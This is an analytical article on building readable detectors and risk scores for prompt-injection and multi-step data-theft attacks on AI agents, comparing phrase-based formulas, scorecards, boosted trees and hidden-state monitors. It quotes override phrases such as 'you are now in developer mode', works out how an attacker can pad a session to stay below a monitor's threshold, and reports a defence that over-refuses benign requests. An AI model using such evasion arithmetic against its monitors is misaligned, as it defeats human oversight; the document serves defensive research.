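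A profile of normal behaviour goes out of date. Yu and colleagues build theirs from the training data, so every supplier, employee and folder that appears later counts as new until someone rebuilds the profile. Operators then see the novelty flag so often that they may stop reading it. Sequeira and Iqbal describe a case in which a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, and the file contains a brand-new account number. Even an up-to-date profile can't settle this case, because the number comes from an untrusted source but the user did ask for the payment.

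Developers should rebuild the profile regularly, print its dates in the alarm, and import new suppliers and staff from the organisation's own records. They should add only reviewed sessions. Otherwise, an attacker could get an address into the profile with one harmless message and later use that address for a theft. Sequeira and Iqbal's system offers some protection, because its list of known values clears a value only if it is both familiar and from a trusted source. The list also leaves out message bodies and web addresses, which change too often for familiarity to be a useful test.

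Missing log fields are harder to notice, because software may fill the gap with a zero. If the log lacks the recipient, a novelty flag of 0 suggests that the address is known, even though it may be new. The satellite engineers who worked with Zytek and colleagues had a related problem and needed the display to mark which values were real and which had been filled in automatically. Features about agents need a third value, "unknown", and the alarm should show it: "The log does not contain the recipient, so the system could not check whether the address is new."

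The system also needs a rule for cases it can't check. Sequeira and Iqbal treat a source they can't match to a recorded call as adversarial. Yang's system sends an action for review if its language-model judge is unavailable, and gives the verdict a low confidence of 0.3. Both choices are cautious, but a logging fault could fill the queue with alarms. It would make sense to hold high-risk actions and send operators one alarm about the fault itself.

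Preventing uncheckable signals starts with the log format. Yang requires a structured record of each action before it runs, with its type, tool, description, parameters, raw content and time. The session identifier is optional, but trajectory features need it. Without it, the log doesn't link the file read at turn 2 to the email at turn 4. Operators would also need the user's request, the tools' responses, and the versions of the lists and profile in use.

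Features can also duplicate one another. In the payroll session, the change in cumulative risk at turn 4 is the risk value of the email tool, which the tool features already identify. The burst score and the read-to-send distance depend on the same email. An operator shown four reasons may think there are four pieces of evidence, when most of them restate one proposed action. Yu and colleagues conclude that the prompt, tool and context groups are largely redundant with the trajectory features for their task. That may be less true elsewhere, because their attacks are synthetic and several trajectory features closely match the attack templates.

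Developers can remove features that another feature fully determines, group the rest by the log event they describe, and write one sentence per event. Grouping also helps when software divides a score among features, because the split between near-duplicates can be arbitrary. But a feature that adds little or nothing to the score may still belong in the alarm. The web page at turn 1 contributes only one risk point, but it is the first place to look for a planted instruction.

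## Rules and additive scores that can be recomputed by hand

The most readable way to combine features that an operator can check into a score is to add them up, using weights chosen in advance or learned from past sessions. An operator can then redo the sum and see which term pushed the score over the threshold.

### A formula with fixed numbers

*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) gives a complete formula for a score that can be recomputed by hand. The formula is meant for proxies, programs that sit between an application and a language model and inspect every request. It uses only text patterns and arithmetic, because calling a second language model to judge each request would add delay and cost, and attackers could manipulate that model too.

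The proxy first scores each turn by comparing the message, from the user or a tool, with lists of suspicious phrases in four categories:

- Role confusion, such as "you are now in developer mode": 0.5
- Instruction seeding, such as "remember this for later": 0.4
- Deferred authority, such as "admin said it was ok": 0.3
- Escalation probing, such as "can you try to bypass": 0.3

A turn's score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, up to a maximum of 1. The score for the whole conversation then has five terms:

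1. Peak: the highest turn score.
2. Persistence: the share of turns with any match, times 0.45.
3. Diversity: 0.15 for each matched category after the first.
4. Escalation: 0.2 if turn scores rise strictly over at least three consecutive turns.
5. Repetition: 0.7 if at least three consecutive pairs of user messages are near copies. Two messages count as near copies if the three-word sequences they share make up more than half of all those found in either. The proxy ignores messages shorter than 20 tokens.

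The proxy caps the total at 1 and blocks the request at 0.7 or above. Corll works through three conversations of four turns each:

| Turn scores | Categories | Calculation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.45 | 0.4125 | Allow |
| 0, 0.3, 0, 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.15 | 0.875 | Block |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 + 1 × 0.45 | 0.95 | Block |

In the first conversation, a single weak match is not enough to flag the conversation. In the third, no single turn reaches the threshold, but the attacker tries to give the model a new role in all four turns. An operator can trace the 0.95 score back to the four matched phrases in about a minute.

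A formula this short also lets people find bad settings by reading it. Corll describes the repetition bonus of 0.7 as near the threshold, but it equals the threshold, so repetition alone triggers a block. A user who sent the same long request about four suppliers, changing only the name, would be blocked without typing a suspicious phrase. With a model of 180 trees, developers would probably find this problem only through testing or complaints.

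### Why an average cannot register persistence

A more obvious way to combine turn scores is a weighted average that counts later turns more heavily. Corll shows why this fails. Suppose that every turn has the same score s, and that turn i has a positive weight w_i. Then

average = (Σ w_i · s) / (Σ w_i) = s · (Σ w_i) / (Σ w_i) = s

An average of per-turn risk scores doesn't rise just because an attack continues. Four turns at 0.5 average 0.5, and so do twenty. The average also can't exceed the highest score, so an attacker who keeps every message below the threshold can go on indefinitely without the average reaching it. Corll tried a weighted average on nine handwritten attacks. Five of them scored between 0.3 and 0.5, although every user turn matched a pattern.

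The paper's claim that a persistent attack gets the same average as one suspicious turn in an otherwise clean conversation is slightly overstated. With Corll's weights, which run from 1 for the first turn to 2 for the last, a single 0.5 at the end of four turns averages about 0.17. The average rises with the share of suspicious turns, but it cannot exceed the highest single-turn score.

This ceiling does the most harm when each turn's score ignores the earlier turns. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes an agent guardrail that smooths its risk scores with a moving average and an average over recent turns. Both averages have the ceiling, but the scores they average already estimate the risk building up over the session, so they can rise during a long attack. The main drawback of smoothing is then delay. If a moving average gives the newest score a weight of 0.2, a jump from 0 to 0.9 first appears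 as 0.18. *DreamGuard* has a separate score for actions that may cause immediate harm.

### What the formula caught and missed

Corll tested the formula on 588 attack conversations and 10,066 benign ones. It flagged 534 of the attacks (90.8% recall) and 121 of the benign conversations (a 1.20% false-positive rate). That rate is per conversation, so the number of daily alarms depends on traffic. All the false positives came from a sample of 10,000 real ChatGPT conversations, and they included role-play, fiction with authority figures and questions about an AI's "modes". Another 60 benign conversations each contained one planted suspicious turn, and the formula flagged none of them.

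The recall figure is harder to generalise. Except for the nine handwritten attacks, Corll assembled the attack conversations from 5,529 sentences in a public collection of adversarial prompts, choosing sentences that fit the formula's four categories. This tests whether the formula adds up matches sensibly, but not how often real attackers use such phrases. A separate experiment suggests that phrase lists can be very narrow. In *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026), Corll ran 75 handwritten patterns for single prompts on a test set with 248 attacks from public sources. Precision was 99.2%, but recall was only 14.1%.

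It is also unclear whether Corll's 90.8% comes from data that wasn't used to tune the formula. Corll reports testing on a fifth of the data that was never used for tuning, but the results cover the same number of conversations as both the full collection and the chart used for tuning. The formula has few settings to tune, so any resulting bias may be small.

In the tuning chart, recall jumped from 77.4% to 89.8% when Corll raised the persistence factor from 0.375 to 0.400, while false positives rose only from 1.11% to 1.19%. Simple arithmetic explains this jump, which Corll calls a phase transition. Two categories have a weight of 0.3. If every turn matches only one of these, the score is 0.3 plus the persistence factor, which is 0.675 at the lower setting and exactly 0.700 at the higher one. About 73 attacks therefore crossed the threshold together.

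The size of the jump depends on how many such attacks Corll put in the test, and its position depends on the weights. If those two categories had each had a weight of 0.25, the jump would have come at a factor of 0.45, so a team that changes a weight has to check the factor again. Corll chose 0.45 because it gave the best F1, but a factor of 0.6 raised recall to 95.9% with 1.51% false positives, which some teams might prefer.

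An attacker can use the same arithmetic to evade the formula. With the factor at 0.45, a single category with a weight of 0.3 must match in eight-ninths of the turns to cause a block. Of the 54 attacks that the formula missed, 39 matched only one such category, and in too few turns. The other 15 opened with harmless turns, which lowered the share of turns that matched. An attacker can send six harmless requests, then four role-confusion messages, and still score only 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.68. Calculating the share over only recent turns would limit this effect, but older matches would no longer count.

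Corll also tested two collections of attacks in innocuous language, one of gradual steering and one of social engineering, and recall was 0% on both. Corll leaves them out of the main results, arguing that phrase matching can't detect such attacks. That is reasonable for judging the arithmetic, but the gap is serious for an operator responsible for agents. The employee in the payroll session typed nothing suspicious, so the session would score zero unless the supplier's page contained a listed phrase.

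### Adding up actions and session signals

A readable score can take the agent's actions into account as well. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSentry*, describe a security monitor that grades each proposed action on six dimensions: the danger of the tool (D₁), the sensitivity of the target (D₂), the danger of the command (D₃), recent high-risk decisions in the session (D₄), the lack of trust in the agent's context (D₅) and evidence of injection (D₆). It combines them in two steps:

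B = w₁₂₃ · max(D₁, D₂, D₃) + w₄D₄ + w₅D₅

S = B · (1 + λD₆/3)

Taking the maximum of the first three handles duplicate features well. A shell command that deletes a password file is dangerous by all three measures, but the formula counts this single action only once.

The multiplication in the second line is harder to read because the number of points that injection evidence adds depends on B. If λ is 0.5 and D₆ is 3, the evidence adds 1 point when B is 2 but only 0.2 when B is 0.4. This is reasonable because a planted instruction matters more when the agent is about to do something dangerous, but the alarm would have to show both factors. It should also show whether the score decided the case, because Wang and colleagues use the score to choose how closely to review an action, and fixed rules can override it.

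A transparent sum can perform badly if its inputs are poor. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, add up three signals: how far the conversation has drifted from its opening subject (weight 0.35), how much sensitive information the model has disclosed (0.45), and whether the model is refusing less often (0.20). On their synthetic benchmark, the sum had an AUC of 0.598, barely better than guessing. At a threshold meant to catch 90% of attacks, it flagged two-thirds of the benign sessions. A small neural network given these and several other signals had an AUC of 0.993.

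Most of the ranking errors came from one type of attack, in which a user gradually collects facts about a person. The benign sessions used for comparison were about historical figures such as Marie Curie, and they set off the disclosure signal more than the attacks did. The AUC for this type was 0.159, so the sum usually scored the benign sessions higher than the attacks. The AUCs for the other two types were 0.985 and 1.000.

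On a later version of the benchmark, with more attack types and reworded text, searching for the best weights raised the AUC only from 0.523 to 0.784. The best weights gave drift no weight and the refusal signal 95%. An operator also could not have checked everything in the sum, because the drift signal is a distance between embeddings.

### Scorecards

The weights so far came mostly from somebody's judgement, but a program can also learn them from labelled sessions and still produce a sum. The simplest result is a scorecard, a model that people apply by adding, subtracting and multiplying a few small numbers. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) calls this a scoring system, and reserves "risk score" for a scorecard with a table that converts the total to a probability. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) traces scorecards to a criminological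 model of 1928, and doctors have developed hundreds. Practitioners quoted in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) like them because they are easy to explain and need no computer.

This invented scorecard for outgoing emails compares the payroll session with one in which an agent sends the payroll summary to a new auditor under a standing instruction.

| Condition | Points | Payroll session | New auditor |
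|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has read a confidential file in this session | +3 | 3 | 3 |
| The recipient is new | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| The user's instructions do not mention an email | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| The user's instructions name the recipient | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Total | | 6 | 1 |

The card shows the reasons for a total and what would change it. If the outside address turned out to belong to a known supplier, the payroll session would drop from 6 points to 4, so the operator knows the address is worth looking up.

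People can also object to a scorecard's terms before anyone uses it. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) includes a learned card for predicting credit card default that adds points for being female. If a security team's card added points for every email sent outside working hours, the team could ask whether it wanted to treat its night staff that way.

The same method can learn different cards from the same data, so an operator shouldn't treat the points as facts about attacks or conclude that a condition is irrelevant because it is missing from the card. *FasterRisk* (2022) shows two such cards, learned from data on breast biopsy patients. One subtracts 2 points for an oval shape, and the other has no entry for oval shapes.

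Scorecards become hard to read when they have too many rows or when the rows overlap. A sleep apnoea scorecard in *Interpretable Machine Learning* gives 2 points for a body mass index of at least 30 and another 2 for at least 40, so a patient at 42 gets both. This is easy to follow in a card with a handful of rows, but operators are unlikely to check the sum of forty rows during triage.

### Logistic regression

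Many scorecards start as a logistic regression, which uses unrounded weights and produces a probability. It first calculates a sum,

z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

where the x values are the features, the β values are learned weights, and β₀ is a starting value. It then converts the sum to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose the starting value is −5, and the weights are 2.1 for a confidential file, 1.4 for a new recipient and 0.8 for a tool that does not fit the request. All three apply in the payroll session, so z = −0.7 and p is about 0.33.

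The weights show the direction and relative size of each effect. A weight of 1.4 multiplies the odds of an attack by e^1.4, or about 4. But people tend to think in probabilities, and the same weight can change a probability by very different amounts. In the payroll session, the new recipient raises the probability from 11% to 33%. If neither of the other conditions applied, the increase would be from 0.7% to 2.7%. An alarm that shows "new recipient: +1.4" is accurate, but few operators will know how to interpret it.

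Rounding the weights gives simple points but loses some accuracy. The three weights above become 2, 1 and 1, so a new recipient counts the same as a poorly fitting tool. Multiplying by 10 before rounding gives 21, 14 and 8, which preserves the differences but is harder to add in one's head. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (2015) reports that the designers of SAPS II, a medical score, multiplied before rounding. The paper notes that rounding generally misses the best set of whole numbers and proposes searching for that set directly.

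Correlated inputs are a more serious problem for the reader. Suppose new recipients are nearly always outside the organisation, and the model has a feature for each. Training can give one feature a weight of 1.4 and the other 0, split the weight equally, or give "new recipient" 2.4 and "outside the organisation" −1.0, and all three versions will make almost the same predictions. The arithmetic in the third version is correct, but an operator would read that sending data outside the organisation lowers the risk, which makes no sense as a reason.

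The number and meaning of the inputs also matter. The linear model that Corll tested in *The Mirror Design Pattern* uses the same kind of sum, but its features are up to 15,000 fragments of three to five characters. Its recall was 96.0%, far above that of the handwritten patterns, and its weights can be inspected. But an operator can learn very little from a list of fragments, and the model flagged 51.9% of a set of benign security documents, many of which quoted attacks. One of the comparison detectors used by Yu and colleagues is even harder to interpret, because it runs a logistic regression on embeddings, whose numbers don't have names.

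### Curves instead of single weights

A logistic regression gives each feature one weight, so every extra unit counts the same. That suits a yes/no flag but may not suit the number of turns between reading a confidential file and sending an email. The risk could be high for the first few turns and then level off. A generalised additive model replaces each product βx with a curve f(x):

z = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

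The operator looks up each feature's contribution on a graph or in a table. For example, a curve might add 1.9 to the score at a distance of two turns, but only 0.2 at ten. The total is still a sum, so the operator can see how much each feature contributed.

The explainable boosting machine, which *InterpretML* (2019) presents as part of a software package, is a modern version. It learns the curves from many small decision trees. Training cycles through the features, fitting a small tree to one feature at a time and correcting the remaining errors a little on each pass. The model stays readable because all the trees for a feature add up to a single curve, as *Using Interpretable Machine Learning to Predict Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2022) explains. In tests cited in *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), the explainable boosting machine performed about as well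 as XGBoost, the kind of tree model Yu and colleagues use.

New recipients and reads of confidential files are both common, but the two together are more worrying than their separate contributions suggest. The explainable boosting machine can add a pairwise term, f(x₁, x₂), for such combinations. The term is a four-cell table if both features are yes/no, or a heatmap, where colour shows the contribution, if both are numerical.

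Pairwise terms are readable in small numbers. A detector with 42 features has 861 possible pairs. The software selects only the most important ones, but *Estimate Deformation Capacity of Non-Ductile RC Shear Walls using Explainable Boosting Machine* (2023) warns that including many pairs makes the final model harder to follow. The method also supports terms with three or more features, although according to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), the standard overview of the model does not display them. A team that wants operators to be able to check the whole sum should leave out these larger terms.

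An operator also needs to know the baseline for each contribution. Developers often shift each curve so that it averages zero over the training data, as *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) describes. A contribution of +1.9 then means 1.9 more than the average training case. If half the training sessions were attacks, that average doesn't represent ordinary activity, and a feature value with a contribution near zero may still be unusual in practice.

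The curves can also have odd shapes. Yu and colleagues generate their attacks from four templates that run for two to four turns. A curve trained on those sessions might well fall when the file read and the email are six turns apart, because the templates contain no such attack. An operator would then see the long gap listed as a reason for lower risk, which would help an attacker who waits between the two steps.

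Someone who looks at the graph can at least notice the dip. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) acknowledges that a transparent model may still make no sense to an expert in the field. It proposes training the full model first and then letting experts remove or add terms, even if accuracy falls somewhat. For an agent detector, those experts should include operators, who would need to review the curves before the model goes live because nobody can redraw a curve while responding to an alarm.

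## Learned detectors and what readability costs in detection

An explainable boosting machine limits each of its trees to one feature or a pair, so people can read the model as a set of curves. Yu and colleagues use the same kind of tree without that limit. Their detector can pick up combinations of three or four features, such as a new recipient that matters only after a sensitive read and a run of risky tool calls. But nobody can draw this model or work through it by hand. A team choosing between the two needs to know how many more attacks the second detector catches by using these combinations.

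### How boosted trees produce a score

A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions that ends in a number. For an outgoing email, a tree might ask whether the agent has read a sensitive file, whether the recipient is new, whether cumulative risk exceeds 5, and whether two of the last three actions were high-risk. Four yeses might lead to +0.4. A tree with four levels has up to 15 questions and 16 end values.

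One small tree is easy to read but usually not very accurate. Gradient boosting builds many of them in sequence, and each one corrects some of the errors that remain:

1. Give every training case the same starting score. If half the cases are attacks, that score is z = 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5.
2. Subtract each case's predicted probability from its label (1 for an attack, 0 for a benign case). Attacks now have an error of +0.5 and benign cases −0.5.
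3. Fit a small tree that predicts these errors from the features.
4. Add a fraction of the tree's output to each score and convert the score to a probability, as in logistic regression. If an attack gains 0.4, its probability rises from 0.50 to about 0.60 and its error shrinks to 0.40.
5. Fit the next tree to the new errors, and repeat.

Yu and colleagues' detector has 180 decision trees, each up to four levels deep. To score a turn, it adds up one leaf value from each tree and converts the total to a probability.

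That is still a sum, but it is harder to check than a scorecard. One reason is size: the whole model can contain 2,700 questions, and a single score can depend on the answers to 720 of them. The bigger problem is that a feature has no fixed contribution. "The recipient is new" may appear in dozens of trees, each time below different questions, so its effect depends on the other answers. Instead of one curve per feature, trees with four levels would need a separate table for each set of four features, and 42 features have 111,930 such sets. Training uses only a small fraction of these sets, but finding out which ones requires going through the trees.

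So an operator could understand all 42 inputs and still not know why the score was 0.91. The description "interpretable enough" applies only to the inputs, not the trees, and Yu and colleagues did not test it.

### The experiment behind the detector

Yu and colleagues found no public collection of labelled multi-turn agent sessions, so they generated 12,000 from templates of ordinary work, such as retrieving files, writing emails and browsing. They trained on 60% of the sessions, used 20% for validation and tested on the remaining 20%, which contained 1,200 benign sessions and 1,200 attacks. Scoring each session after every turn gave about 6,000 test cases. The attacks came from four families:

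- Split exfiltration (two turns): the agent reads a sensitive file, then emails it to an outside recipient.
- Context laundering (four turns): harmless web fetches come before the same theft.
- Privilege drift (four turns): the agent moves step by step from low-risk to high-risk tools.
- Staged burst (three turns): the agent reads sensitive files back to back, then sends everything at once.

They compared the trees with simpler defences. A rule filter looked for words about overriding instructions, secrets and actions, and required three matches. Two other detectors used Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to turn text into embeddings, and then ran a logistic regression on those. One received only the current turn and any outside content, while the other received the last three turns. (A fourth baseline turned out to be identical to the one-turn detector.)

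| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC | Attacks stopped | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule filter | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 68% | 0.4 ms |
| Language model, one turn | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 15% | 43.0 ms |
| Language model, three turns | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 77% | 43.1 ms |
| Boosted trees | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 92% | 4.6 ms |

The rule filter flagged only a quarter of adversarial partial sessions (a recall of 0.25), but it could stop 68% of attacks because one flag before the theft is enough to stop an attack. According to Yu and colleagues, the filter mainly caught sensitive filenames visible in a single turn, which an operator could check at a glance.

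The trees stopped the most attacks and, on a single processor thread, ran about nine times faster than the language models did on a graphics card. But one in ten of their flags was wrong, compared with at most one in a hundred for the other detectors. If about half of the test cases were adversarial, that means the trees flagged roughly 7% of the benign ones.

The gap between 68% and 92% can't be attributed to readability alone, because the detectors differed in their inputs as well as their models. The filter used the words of one turn, while the trees used 42 features describing the whole session. The single-turn detectors were also unlikely to do well, since Yu and colleagues deliberately spread the signs of an attack over several turns.

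The trees had an advantage too, because several trajectory features closely matched the attack templates. The experiment therefore tests whether the detector recognises patterns its designers already had in mind. An attacker who used a different pattern might evade it much more often.

To find out which features mattered, Yu and colleagues retrained the detector with one group at a time, and then with each group left out:

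| Feature group | Number | F1, this group alone | Attacks stopped, this group alone | F1 without it | Attacks stopped without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 11 | 0.57 | 62% | 0.75 | 87% |
| Session | 8 | 0.74 | 86% | 0.65 | 86% |
| Tool | 6 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.77 | 95% |
| Context | 6 | 0.27 | 33% | 0.82 | 97% |
| Trajectory | 11 | 0.76 | 87% | 0.68 | 76% |
| All five | 42 | 0.81 | 94% | | |

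Removing the trajectory features reduces the share of attacks stopped the most, from 94% to 76%. The paper describes this removal as the most damaging, but removing the session features lowers F1 slightly more (to 0.65, compared with 0.68 without the trajectory features).

These results give some support for using a shorter model. Removing either the tool features or the context features did not reduce the share of attacks stopped, and a model with only the 11 trajectory features stopped 87%. But differences of a few points are hard to trust here, because the full model has an F1 of 0.76 in the main results and 0.81 in this comparison, and Yu and colleagues don't explain why. That gap is as large as the one between using all 42 features and using only the 11 trajectory features.

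### What the score predicts

Yu and colleagues label partial sessions by their eventual outcome, so if a session leads to theft of sensitive data or an unauthorised privileged command, they label every turn adversarial, including the first.

In context laundering, the first turn is a harmless web fetch, and the same fetch can open a benign session. If the two look identical, no detector can tell them apart, and training pushes the score towards the share of such sessions that were attacks. If 60 of 100 training sessions that opened with a certain fetch were attacks, the best score for that fetch is 0.60. A system that restricts actions at 0.5 would then restrict the fetch, even though it is harmless.

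A recall of 0.66 may be better than it looks, because some of the missed cases are turns that contain nothing to detect. But a correct flag on a first turn may mean that the detector has learned a quirk of the templates. An accurate explanation of a first-turn flag would be "Sessions that began like this often ended in data theft," which gives the operator very little to investigate.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, tested a different way of using the same kind of label. Their detector also scores partial sessions and also knows only how each training session ended. But in unsafe sessions, it gives later turns more weight during training:

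w_t = [max(0, (t/T − ρ)/(1 − ρ))]^γ

Here t is the turn number, T is the number of turns in the session, ρ sets where the weight begins to rise, and γ sets how sharply it rises. With ρ = 0.25 and γ = 1, for example, the turns of a four-turn attack get weights of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so an opening web fetch no longer counts as an example of an attack.

When Li and colleagues instead gave every turn the full label, the detector warned before the end in 87% of unsafe sessions, up from 41%. But the precision of those early alerts fell from 75.9% to 56.6%. About half the sessions in that benchmark were unsafe, so the early alerts were only slightly better than guesses. On a second benchmark, precision did not fall (78.0% against 77.5%), but the fully labelled version gave fewer early warnings. How much the simple labelling rule hurts detection seems to depend on the data, and Yu and colleagues did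 not measure this on theirs.

### Detectors that use hidden states

Some detectors replace readable inputs with a language model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Operators can't interpret these numbers directly, but the two systems below still attach some information to the score, in quite different ways.

TRACES runs the session through a separate language model and extracts that model's hidden state at each of the agent's actions. It compares each state with eight learned patterns, which Li and colleagues call mechanisms. A small neural network then updates a running summary at each step and turns it into a risk score.

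Li and colleagues tested TRACES on ATBench, a collection of 1,000 agent sessions. With Llama-3.1-8B as the separate model, TRACES had an F1 of 0.86 on complete sessions, against 0.81 for the best existing detector they tested. Its advantage was larger on unfinished sessions. Averaged over the first 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of each session, its AUC was 0.78 with Llama and 0.82 with Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.63 for the best alternative. Besides attacks, ATBench's "unsafe" label covers problems such as agents wasting money or relying on bad data.

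The mechanisms have no names when training ends, so Li and colleagues looked at the steps that activated each one most strongly and summarised what those steps had in common. They called one mechanism "retrieval mismatch" because in those steps the agent kept working after its tools had returned irrelevant pages. Unsafe sessions supplied 96.7% of its strongest examples. Two other mechanisms, each at 90%, got nearly the same description. A security operator would probably care most about the mechanism for logging in with credentials and looking up sensitive accounts, but only 56.7% of its strongest examples came from unsafe sessions, not far above the benchmark's average.

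These names would look good in an alarm, but they account for only part of the score. When Li and colleagues gave the detector only the mechanisms, F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.67. With only the raw hidden states, it was 0.77. An operator given "retrieval mismatch" as the reason would therefore be reading a summary that someone wrote from a few strong examples and that leaves out the more informative part of the input.

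The names would also be little help with some mistakes. In one safe session, the agent checked an invoice, confirmed that the payee was active and verified, and then sent a payment reminder. The risk score jumped when the agent confirmed the payee. An operator would have to work out alone that the step that set off the alarm was a sensible precaution.

DART, described by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, uses the hidden states of the agent's own model. It divides the session into segments, each made up of a new user message or tool response and whatever the agent wrote just before it. For each segment i, it measures how far the hidden state moved in a direction associated with harmful sessions:

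r_i = (h_(i+1) − h_i) · u

Here h_i is the hidden state before the segment, h_(i+1) is the state after it, and u is the direction. The session's score is the sum of these movements, so it divides exactly among the segments, much as a scorecard's total divides among its rows. In the payroll session, the supplier's web page might contribute 2.9 of the total 3.6. The operator would know to open that page first, but not which sentence on it mattered or why.

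Ordinary segments also move the hidden state a little, depending on where they come in the session and which tool produced them. Over many turns these movements add up, just as harmless web fetches do in the cumulative-risk feature. To make the sum useful, Wang and colleagues removed the average benign movement and the main ways benign movements vary. On ASEval, a benchmark that plants harmful instructions in otherwise normal sessions, this raised AUC from 0.57–0.71, depending on the model, to 0.90–0.98.

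With that correction, DART caught 60% to 85% of the ASEval attacks and raised no false alarms. The segment with the largest contribution was a planted one 78% to 83% of the time on five of the six models, compared with 22% to 30% by chance, and 67.5% of the time on the sixth. This would help an operator search a long session, although the alarm would still point to the wrong place in at least one attack out of six.

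The other main benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, splits a harmful task into requests that each look acceptable. DART caught every attack in this benchmark and flagged 12% of benign sessions on average. Every turn contributes to the harm, so an alarm that highlighted a single segment could make the attack look simpler to the operator than it was. Each test used only 40 harmful and 40 benign sessions per model, so all these rates are rough.

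When DART raises an alarm, it quotes the suspicious segment to the agent with an instruction not to follow it. On MT-AgentRisk, this cut the share of successful attacks from 84% to 25%. In tests with simpler injections, however, it raised the success rate of data-stealing attacks on one small model from 33% to 87%. Wang and colleagues explain that the model treated the quoted instruction as a new one. The same problem could arise when a team passes alarms to an AI assistant for triage.

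DART adds 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step. It also needs the hidden states of the agent's model, which companies that use a model through a provider's interface normally can't access. TRACES avoids this requirement by using a separate model.

### A language model that grades each turn

The defence in *THRD* is easier to read on the surface. A language model gives the current request a grade R from 1 to 5. It also judges whether the conversation so far looks malicious and whether the previous answer may have helped the user do harm. The system combines these judgements into a score:

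F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) · H

H is zero if both earlier judgements were favourable and positive otherwise. Its multiplier shrinks as R rises, so history matters most when the current request looks harmless. For example, if a bad history makes H equal to 2, a request graded 3 scores 3 + 0.5 · 2 = 4, instead of the 3 it would score with a clean history. The system adds a penalty if the score has not fallen over three turns. It answers normally up to 2.0, answers with restrictions up to 3.5, and refuses above that. After one refusal, it refuses everything else in the conversation.

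An operator could recompute F in a few seconds. The grades are a language model's judgements, so nobody can recompute them, but an operator can read the request and decide whether a 4 seems fair, which they couldn't do with a hidden state.

*THRD* tested its defence against two automated attack programs on two chat models. The defence reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 73–100% to 0.2–4.0%. The refusal rate for harmless requests that sound dangerous rose by 2.8 percentage points on both models, to 12.4% and 18.8%. Many of these refusals came from single words, such as "kill" in a question about killing a computer process. None of the tests involved an agent with tools.

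The system refused at the opening turn in only 18% of attacks on one model and 29% on the other. Most attacks evidently began with a turn that looked acceptable, and the labels of Yu and colleagues create the same difficulty for first turns.

Speed is the main obstacle to using this method before every action. It took about 15 seconds per turn on one model and 22 on the other, over 3,000 times as long as the boosted trees. That delay might be acceptable for rechecking alarms raised by a faster detector.

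### Whether readability has to cost anything

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin argues that complicated models often perform no better than simple ones on well-prepared structured data with meaningful features. If she is right, a detector may not have to become less readable to catch more attacks, though the comparisons so far might suggest otherwise.

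Part of her argument is that when data is limited, many quite different models will usually predict almost equally well. If that group is large, it probably includes a model that people can read. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used to predict reoffending. A list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences was about as accurate.

Someone who can read a model will notice a badly defined feature or a curve that makes no sense, fix it and train again. Readability can improve accuracy over several rounds this way, even if the first readable model is slightly less accurate. The flaw in the read-to-send distance described earlier is a good candidate for this kind of repair.

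The usual reply is that this works for tables of well-chosen features but not for raw text or images. An agent session is mostly text, so somebody has to turn it into features before a simple model can use it. That step may lose accuracy, since Zavrak's detectors did much better with embeddings of the text than with readable metadata. Even if a simple, accurate model probably exists, finding it can take a lot of computing and expert time. A difference that looks negligible in a research paper may also matter in a busy centre, where one more percentage point on the false-positive rate means 100 more alarms for every 10,000 benign sessions.

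In the credit-scoring tests mentioned earlier, explainable boosting machines performed about as well as XGBoost. This supports Rudin's argument, and credit data, like the 42 features, are structured and mostly meaningful. But attackers may change their behaviour every week to evade a model, which borrowers generally don't do.

The evidence from agents is mixed. Wang and colleagues compared DART with AgentSpec, which uses handwritten rules to block actions such as messaging an unauthorised recipient. On one set of simple injections in a workplace chat tool, the rules stopped every attack on all six models, while DART missed some. But the rules were less flexible, because their list of approved recipients came from one model's normal behaviour. With two other models, they blocked so much legitimate work that only 40% and 10% of benign tasks succeeded. On MT-AgentRisk, where each step looks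 permissible, the rules never triggered, and 80% to 100% of attacks succeeded. A version of DART that halted the agent stopped every attack.

Readable rules can be the better choice for attacks that require one clearly forbidden action, but useless for other attacks. However, AgentSpec judged single actions while DART followed the whole session, so the test doesn't show how well a readable detector could do if it also followed the whole session. Mishra and colleagues' comparison of weighted sums with a neural network has a similar problem, because the network received additional signals.

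Yu and colleagues did not measure how much detection performance, if any, a readable model would lose on their 42 features. A fair test would hold the features fixed and change only the model, but they ran no scorecard, logistic regression or explainable boosting machine on those features. They used logistic regression once, on embeddings.

An additive model without pairwise terms may lose little detection accuracy, because several trajectory features already combine events. Most of these attacks are combinations, such as reading a file and then sending it, and the model can represent a combination only if its inputs already contain it. The read-to-send distance, for instance, exists only if both events have happened, so one curve for that feature can capture what would otherwise need a pairwise term. This is still an untested guess, and it may fail for attacks that the designers did not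 anticipate.

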